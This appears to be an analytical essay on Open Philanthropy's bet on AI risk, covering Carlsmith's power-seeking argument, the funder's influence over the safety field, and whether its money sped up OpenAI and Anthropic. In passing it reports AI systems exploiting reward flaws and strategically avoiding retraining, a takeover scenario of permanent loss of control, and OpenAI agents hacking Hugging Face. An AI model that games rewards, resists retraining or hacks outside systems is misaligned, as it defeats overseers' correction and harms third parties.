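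Open Philanthropy's best reply is a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for it in 2021. He restated the argument without a sudden leap and gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened:

1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that plan, act for themselves and understand how to gain power (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%).
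4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Critics can now say which step they reject, which was hard to do with the older texts. But the probabilities are personal judgments, and raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would increase the result to 12%.

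Later evidence partly supports both sides. Berger and Oehlsen pointed out that AI systems have exploited flaws in their rewards and behaved strategically to avoid being retrained. Training therefore doesn't reliably produce the goals developers want, which weakens Garfinkel's second objection. But researchers caught these failures in fairly weak systems, as one would expect from his first objection.

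### One funder and its field

Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million for AI in 2016, when the whole AI safety field spent an estimated $6.6 million. Its grants covered several years, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it was clearly going to dominate the field. Choosing causes by neglectedness makes this almost inevitable, because the fewer other funders there are, the more influence a large newcomer has over who gets hired and what they study.

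Academic critics think this has affected what the field believes. In a 2024 article for the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described AI safety as a community whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They looked at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and found that all of them were based on ideas from effective altruism. A student might learn about the risk from a forum, get advice from a charity, win a prize and take a research job, and at each stage people who share the same assumptions would judge the student's work.

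Journalists have raised a similar concern about politics. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics quoted in the article feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as biased software, and towards rules that suited the leading AI companies.

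Open Philanthropy's staff answer that they fund people who disagree. Berger and Oehlsen gave the example of two papers from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that AI models could help people with little training develop new pathogens. The other found that such models didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. It denied having any "institutional view" on AI, and said its staff and grantees often disagree.

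These disagreements are real, but they are mostly about how large the danger is or how soon it will come. A researcher who thinks the whole subject is a distraction has little reason to apply. Hiring can also narrow opinion. Open Philanthropy first funded the training programme MATS in 2019, with $250,000. MATS started with five fellows and now trains about 100 at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger noted that alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. He also disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager.

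MATS is evidence that Karnofsky's plan to build a field worked, but the same figures also show why critics worry. The program accepts only 4–7% of applicants, who presumably wanted such careers already, so that 80% can't all be attributed to the grant.

Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support ideas with a strong ethical argument, even if they could not win a majority or find a market. That is a good defence of paying for research, but it is less convincing for paying people who advise legislators, because voters have a stronger claim to decide how laws are made.

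Open Philanthropy accepts that more donors would reduce the problem, and its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that they would make for a more effective coalition. It also faces criticism from the opposite side, by people in the industry who think the fears are overstated. Coefficient Giving said it renamed its AI programme partly because some people had mistaken its concern about risk for opposition to technology.

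### Did money for safety speed AI up?

Open Philanthropy had heard this objection a year before the decision. In its *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), Christiano said that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared. But he also thought advanced AI might help with other existential risks, and he was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI probably did little to speed up the company, since it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had already committed. The method of training AI on human preferences, which two of the technical advisers helped to develop, may have mattered more, because it made chatbots far more useful. But Open Philanthropy didn't pay for most of that work, and other researchers could have found the method.

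The third is Anthropic, which is harder to dismiss. Amodei and Olah, two of Karnofsky's three main advisers on timing, were among its founders, and Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November 2026. The couple's investment was not an Open Philanthropy grant, but Anthropic grew out of the same small circle, with some of the same money, and is now one of the companies advancing AI fastest.

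Moskovitz himself is uneasy about the result. He told *The New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing" (statement reproduced in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He urged the company and its rivals to slow down. The couple had moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

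Defenders reply that someone would have built these systems anyway, and that it is better if some of the builders worry about safety. Amodei made a version of this argument to CNBC. He compared recent advances to a car that can go 200 miles an hour when people used to drive at 60, and said Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. In his comparison, Anthropic is still going 50% faster than people used to. The argument also depends on whether Anthropic's rivals would have developed AI just as fast without it, which nobody can observe.

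On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. He said the OpenAI grant had bought a board seat at a crucial early stage. The value of such seats now looks doubtful. Toner joined the same board after leaving Open Philanthropy and helped dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

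It is hard to judge whether the benefits of Open Philanthropy's safety work outweigh any harm from speeding up AI. Suppose each extra year of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the funder's support brought advanced AI forward by three months. Its safety work would then have to reduce the risk by more than 0.25 percentage points to have a net benefit. Both the one-point and three-month figures could easily be ten times larger or smaller. Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's work on AI governance, wrote in 2020 that he did not know whether speeding up AI would make a good outcome more or less likely. Neither the critics' charge nor the claim of a net benefit has been proven.

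### Was it a good bet?

Given what Karnofsky knew in 2016, he was right to make AI risk a focus area. The stakes were plausibly enormous, almost nobody else was funding the work, and researchers could name problems to start on. His case for putting it first was weaker, because he had not studied many of the other developments that might transform the world, his timing estimate came from a handful of people, and he gave few signs of having sought out the colleague who disagreed.

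But the ranking took only $11 million in grants and a large part of a few people's time, and he could have reversed it the next year. A funder doesn't need overwhelming evidence for a decision of that size, especially if waiting would mean starting a field too late. It was a reasonable bet, although he could have documented it much better.

Events have supported Karnofsky's view of the stakes and the timing. As of late 2026, AI models do much of the engineering work at leading companies and help build their own successors. In July a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days. People still do most jobs, so AI has not clearly met Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative, but very few people would now call his 10% estimate too high. Berger wrote in his letter that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted the last few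 years much better than he had.

Fast progress in AI doesn't show that the grants helped. One encouraging sign is that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Open Philanthropy helped to start, as one of two outside organisations to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Berger said such groups would not exist without philanthropy. One aim of the 2016 decision was to have experts available when something went wrong. Nobody knows yet whether their work will prevent a much larger accident, and a field that needs decades to mature gets less done if the technology arrives early.

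If Karnofsky's reasoning was right, a fairer complaint may be that Open Philanthropy was slow to act on it. Eight years after the ranking, it gave only $46 million to technical AI safety research, and Berger acknowledged a "slow start" by the team responsible. He said the field had lacked useful lines of research, and that by early 2025 more capable models had made experiments easier. Technical giving then more than tripled to $157 million in a year. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable because money can't quickly produce experienced researchers, though Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that a funder should start early for that reason.
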